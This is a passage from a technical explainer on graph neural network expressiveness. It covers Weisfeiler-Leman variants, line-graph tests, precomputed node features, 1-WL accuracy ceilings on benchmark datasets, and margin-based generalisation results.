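$$\{\!\!\{c(u,w) : w \in V\}\!\!\}, \qquad \{\!\!\{c(w,v) : w \in V\}\!\!\}.$$

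For two adjacent nodes $u$ and $v$ in a triangle or a hexagon, the separate multisets show only that each node has two neighbours. The joint multiset also shows whether they share a neighbour, which they do only in the triangle. Oblivious 2-WL uses the separate multisets and separates no more graphs than colour refinement. *Empowering GNNs via Edge-Aware Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm* (Liu, Yu and Ji, 2022) notes that the oblivious test needs tuples with one more node to match the folklore test. The "3-WL" in papers that use the oblivious test therefore separates the same graphs as the test called 2-WL here.

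Larger tuples let a network count larger patterns. Chen and colleagues proved that oblivious $k$-WL can count every pattern with up to $k$ nodes, so folklore $k$-WL can count those with up to $k+1$. After $T$ rounds, oblivious $k$-WL still cannot count induced paths with $(k+1)2^T$ or more nodes, so with $k=3$ and two rounds it cannot count those with 16 or more.

Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It keeps one state per node but also gives each node the states at both ends of every edge between two of its neighbours. The network separates more graphs than colour refinement and fewer than 2-WL. In a graph without triangles, no two neighbours of a node are adjacent, so the network reduces to GIN and cannot separate decalin from bicyclopentyl.

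### Pairs of edges

The line graph of a graph has one node for each original edge, and two of its nodes are adjacent if the original edges share an end. Whitney proved in 1932 that connected graphs with isomorphic line graphs are themselves isomorphic, except that a triangle and a three-leaf star both have a triangle as their line graph. The line graph therefore preserves almost all information about the original, but colour refinement may be unable to use that information.

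Yang (2026) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler-Leman* that colour refinement is strictly weaker on line graphs than on the original graphs. For example, colour refinement can separate a cube from a graph in which three nodes are joined pairwise, each pair by two separate two-edge paths. It does so in one round, because the cube's nodes all have degree 3 while the other graph's have degree 2 or 4. But both graphs have twelve edges, and each edge touches four others, so colour refinement gives every node in both line graphs the same colour and can't separate them.

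By contrast, Yang proved that, leaving aside Whitney's exception, 2-WL on line graphs of connected graphs separates everything that 2-WL separates on the originals, and more. One gain is that it can count sets of four mutually adjacent nodes. If edges $ab$ and $cd$ share no node, only the edges $ac$, $ad$, $bc$ and $bd$ could touch both, and all four exist exactly when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are mutually adjacent. Each such set contains three pairs of disjoint edges, or six if order counts. The rook's graph has eight such sets, and therefore 48 ordered pairs of disjoint edges with all four connecting edges present, while the Shrikhande graph has none.

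Yang also tested the method on BREC, a benchmark of 400 pairs of graphs that colour refinement cannot separate. 2-WL separated 270 pairs using the original graphs and 359 using their line graphs. PPGN can in theory match 2-WL, but it separated only 233.

The extra power takes much more computing time. On 15 strongly regular graphs with 25 nodes and 150 edges each, 2-WL took 0.2 seconds in total and separated none of the 105 pairs. The line-graph version separated all of them in 230 seconds, and ordinary 3-WL did the same in 48 seconds. Neither the line-graph test nor 3-WL is stronger in general, because each separates some graphs that the other does not. A network with untrained weights reproduced every result of the line-graph test, which confirms the network's power to separate graphs but does not test its predictions.

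### Features computed in advance

A program can also search the graph for chosen patterns and add to each node's features which patterns it belongs to, or how many times it appears in each. The network then runs as usual and remains equivariant. The main difficulty is choosing the patterns. Counting triangles separates the hexagon from the two triangles, but decalin and bicyclopentyl differ only in longer cycles.

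Positional features describe where a node lies in the whole graph. Egressy and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks with Precomputed Node Features*, place the nodes in a plane so that straight-line distances approximate distances in the graph. If $p_i$ is the position of node $i$ and $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps between nodes $i$ and $j$, their program looks for positions that minimise

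$$\sum_{i<j} \frac{\big(\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{d_{ij}^2}.$$

Each node's coordinates in a layout of the graph become features. The layout starts at random, so its orientation is arbitrary, but nodes that are near each other in the graph stay close together in the layout. A network can use this closeness to judge whether two neighbours of a node are adjacent to each other.

They compared these coordinates with three other kinds of feature. The first lists each node's distance to every other node. The second is a canonical ID for each node, computed by the isomorphism program nauty so that every copy of the same graph gets the same IDs. The third is a set of random bits for each node, redrawn each time the network processes the graph.

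The task was to decide whether each node belongs to a given pattern, with 1,000 regular graphs for training and 1,000 for testing. An ordinary MPNN can do no better than chance on regular graphs. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

| Network | Triangle | Cycle of length 4 | Cycle of length 6 | Four mutually adjacent nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
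| GIN with all distances | 0.686 | 0.597 | 0.548 | 0.598 |
| GIN with canonical IDs | 0.943 | 0.605 | 0.560 | 0.673 |
| GIN with two random bits | 0.949 | 0.701 | 0.622 | 0.546 |
| GIN with two layout coordinates | 0.968 | 0.910 | 0.723 | 0.780 |
| PPGN | 0.707 | 0.742 | 0.623 | 0.629 |

The scores differ widely from what the theory alone would suggest. A network can represent a function if some choice of weights computes it. It learns the function if training finds weights that fit the training graphs, and it generalises if those weights also give good answers on new graphs. Egressy and Wattenhofer proved that a large enough GIN with all distances or with canonical IDs can distinguish any two non-isomorphic graphs. Yet both did worse than two layout coordinates, which carry no such guarantee because two nodes can have the same coordinates. PPGN can in theory detect cycles of length three,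 four and six, but it also scored well below the best network. Egressy and Wattenhofer had to adapt it from classifying graphs to classifying nodes, which may have lowered its score.

Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 graphs helped some features much more than others. The score for cycles of length four rose from 0.624 to 0.970 with canonical IDs, but only from 0.689 to 0.709 with random bits and from 0.577 to 0.635 with all distances. The list of distances follows the arbitrary order of the nodes, which probably makes it hard to use. The earlier experiment with random node IDs showed a similar gap between what a network can represent and what it learns.

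### Does the bound limit accuracy on common datasets?

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, measured how much the bound matters on eleven datasets that earlier papers had used to test more expressive networks. He computed the share of graphs that colour refinement identifies, counting isomorphic copies as one graph. He also computed the highest accuracy that any deterministic MPNN could reach on each dataset. Such a network must give the same prediction to all graphs with the same colour counts, so it does best by predicting the most common label in each group.

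The table shows eight of the datasets. The first four contain molecules and proteins with labelled nodes, and the other four are social networks without node labels. All figures except the number of graphs are percentages.

| Dataset | Graphs | Graphs without a duplicate | Identified after 1 round | Identified after 3 rounds | Highest possible accuracy after 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 188 | 87 | 32.3 | 96.3 | 100 |
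| NCI1 | 4,110 | 97 | 94.2 | 100 | 99.8 |
| ENZYMES | 600 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 |
| COLLAB | 5,000 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |
| IMDB-B | 1,000 | 42 | 100 | 100 | 88.6 |
| IMDB-M | 1,500 | 19 | 100 | 100 | 63.3 |
| REDDIT-B | 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Duplicate graphs, not the limits of colour refinement, cause the low ceilings for the two IMDB datasets. Most graphs in these datasets have isomorphic copies, some with different labels, and no invariant network can give two copies different predictions. Zopf's figures show that colour refinement distinguishes all the non-isomorphic graphs in both datasets, although he at one point describes limited expressiveness as most severe there. After three rounds of colour refinement, duplicates account for all the lost accuracy in the table. On MUTAG, the few graphs that colour refinement fails to distinguish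 have the same label, so they don't lower the ceiling.

Node labels help because they greatly increase the number of possible colours. NCI1 has 37 node labels. After one round, a node with three neighbours can have any of 37 labels and any of 9,139 multisets of neighbour labels, which gives 338,143 possible colours. Without labels, its colour records only that it has three neighbours. Most atoms in real molecules are of a few common types, so far fewer colours occur. Still, counting the labels in each graph, without any message passing, identifies 56.3% of the distinct graphs in NCI1, compared with 0.3% for the number of nodes alone. Continuous features such as payment amounts can give almost every node its own colour from the start.

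Removing the labels makes less difference after several rounds. The highest possible accuracy on NCI1 without labels is 85.2% after one round but 99.4% after three. On PROTEINS it rises from 95.2% to 97.5%.

Zopf also trained one-layer networks to see how closely they could fit the data. GIN reached 99.3% on NCI1, near the one-layer ceiling, but only 76.2% on COLLAB, where the ceiling is 98.0%. GAT reached 51.0% on REDDIT-B, where the ceiling is 100%. The gaps on COLLAB and REDDIT-B come from the networks' architecture or training rather than from the bound.

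More expressive features would therefore have little room to improve accuracy on such datasets, and Egressy and Wattenhofer's results are consistent with this. On eight common benchmarks, seven of which are in the table, random bits changed GIN's accuracy by less than two percentage points in either direction. Layout coordinates were the best addition on regular graphs, but they lowered accuracy on seven of the eight benchmarks, including from 82.2% to 74.4% on NCI1. Canonical IDs lowered it on all eight.

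The ceilings do not fully support Zopf's conclusion that good performance does not require more expressive networks. They measure how well a network could fit a fixed collection of graphs, and if every graph has different colour counts from the others, a network could reach 100% by memorising the labels.

### Separable graphs with unpredictable labels

Suppose each graph consists of either a hexagon or two triangles, plus a separate path of random length, and a network has to predict whether the graph contains the hexagon or the triangles. If no path length occurs twice in the training set, colour refinement separates all the training graphs, so the highest possible training accuracy is 100%. But the colours differ only because of the paths, whose lengths are unrelated to the answer, so the network does no better than chance on new graphs. Adding a feature that marks nodes in triangles solves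 the task.

Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024) proved in *Weisfeiler–Leman at the margin* that colour refinement can separate two classes of graphs after one round even when no linear classifier of the colour counts can. In the examples they constructed, marking the nodes that belong to one suitable pattern makes the classes linearly separable. The preprint stated the impossibility result without the restriction to linear classifiers, which the published version includes.

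In experiments on 1,000 such graphs at each of four sizes, ordinary MPNNs scored between 47.9% and 49.0% on test graphs, no better than guessing, even though they are not linear. With the pattern feature, they scored 100%. High ceilings like Zopf's therefore don't guarantee that an MPNN will do better than guessing on new graphs.

### When more power helps and when it hurts

Classical learning theory seems to be an argument against expressive networks. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a theorem that, for graphs with at most $n$ nodes and binary features, the VC dimension of sufficiently wide MPNNs with $L$ layers equals the largest number of these graphs that colour refinement can separate in $L$ rounds. Separating more graphs therefore raises the VC dimension, which weakens the guarantee that a network that does well in training will also do well on new graphs. This argument cannot explain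 why substructure features often improve predictions.

Franks and colleagues explain the difference by margins. Suppose a network turns each graph into a vector and a flat boundary separates the vectors of the two classes. The margin $\lambda$ is the distance from the best such boundary to the nearest vectors. If all the vectors fit in a ball of radius $r$, the VC dimension of classifiers with this margin is proportional to

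$$\frac{r^2}{\lambda^2},$$

however many coordinates the vectors have. Doubling the margin at the same radius divides this number by four. Extra power can therefore improve the guarantee if it moves the classes apart, but it weakens the guarantee if it makes the margin smaller relative to the radius.

They prove that adding pattern features increases the margin if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs of different classes is larger than the largest increase between graphs of the same class. The proof is for one representation of the colour counts, in which finer colours never bring two graphs closer together. For ordinary normalised colour counts, they construct graphs that move closer together when the features are added.

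The results on real data were mixed. The table compares linear classifiers that use colour counts on three datasets without node labels, before and after adding features for cycles of length three and four.

| Dataset | Cycle features | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | no | 90.4 | 34.1 | 0.023 |
| ENZYMES | yes | 97.5 | 40.6 | 0.020 |
| PROTEINS | no | 79.9 | 68.1 | 0.090 |
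| PROTEINS | yes | 90.5 | 65.2 | 0.056 |
| MUTAG | no | 88.9 | 83.7 | 0.073 |
| MUTAG | yes | 88.6 | 84.7 | 0.065 |

On PROTEINS, the features raised training accuracy but lowered test accuracy, and the gap between them grew from 11.8 to 25.3 points as the margin shrank. On ENZYMES, the gap hardly changed, so test accuracy rose along with training accuracy. A margin concerns only this gap, so it cannot by itself predict test accuracy. When neural networks replaced the linear classifiers, pattern features improved test accuracy on all five real datasets in the study.

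Another experiment used 1,000 random 20-node graphs for each of several edge probabilities. The classifier predicted the number of 4-cycles in each graph, with or without a feature marking the nodes that lie on an induced 4-cycle. The values in the second column follow from the edge probability.

| Edge probability | Expected induced cycles of length 4 | Test accuracy without feature | Test accuracy with feature | Margin with feature |
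|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 92.3 | 99.9 | 0.037 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 46.8 | 98.2 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 5.4 | 78.9 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 58 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 0.002 |

With the feature, training accuracy was 100% in every row, but at an edge probability of 0.3 the classifier learned almost nothing that applied to new graphs. With 58 induced cycles among 20 nodes, nearly every node lies on one, so the feature hardly varies. There are also many more possible answers, with few examples of each. The margin is the same to three decimal places in the last two rows, so it does not explain the sharp drop in test accuracy between them.

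The theory of Franks and colleagues covers networks that end in a linear classifier, and their proof that training finds the largest margin covers only networks that are linear throughout. It is unclear how far either result applies to ordinary networks.

*Graph Representational Learning* (2025) proves a bound on a network's errors, and the bound grows with the structural distance between the training and test graphs. This distance depends on the network, because a more expressive one responds to more differences between graphs. Adding expressive power generally preserves generalisation up to the level that the labels require. Beyond that level, the network also responds to irrelevant differences, which can weaken the bound considerably.

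*Rademacher Meets Colors* (2025) uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A network must give inputs with the same colour the same output, so it cannot fit random labels that differ between them. A finer colouring imposes fewer of these restrictions, which makes noise easier to fit. Both papers prove upper bounds on error, so they show how extra power could make predictions worse but don't prove that it must.

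A network can also predict better without separating more graphs. Yang notes that several message-passing networks on line graphs have reportedly achieved better results on practical tasks, even though in theory they separate fewer graphs than ordinary MPNNs. The line graph may make useful information easier to learn, or the gains may come from edge features or training.

### Tasks that need more than colour refinement

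Some tasks require more power than an MPNN has. If two inputs have the same colours but different correct answers, every MPNN gets at least one of them wrong, and more data or better training cannot change this. Two examples are deciding whether a node lies on a triangle and deciding whether one other customer record shares both a phone number and an email address with the marked one.

How much this lowers accuracy depends on how often such inputs occur and whether other signs reveal the answer. When Egressy and Wattenhofer repeated their tasks on random graphs with varying degrees, the additions made little difference. The tests on financial data likewise showed that an addition can be essential for some patterns yet barely change the overall score. But a small average loss may be unacceptable if the rare failures are the cases that matter, as in a search for a particular laundering pattern.

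Zopf's calculation can be a first check before choosing a network. Egressy and Wattenhofer similarly suggest running colour refinement first and adding features only for the difficult cases. If the highest possible accuracy is low even after removing duplicates, the task needs more expressive power. A high value is weaker evidence that the task doesn't need it, because the colours may separate the graphs by details unrelated to the labels. In that case, one can add a feature for a pattern that should matter and compare accuracy with and without it on graphs held out of training.
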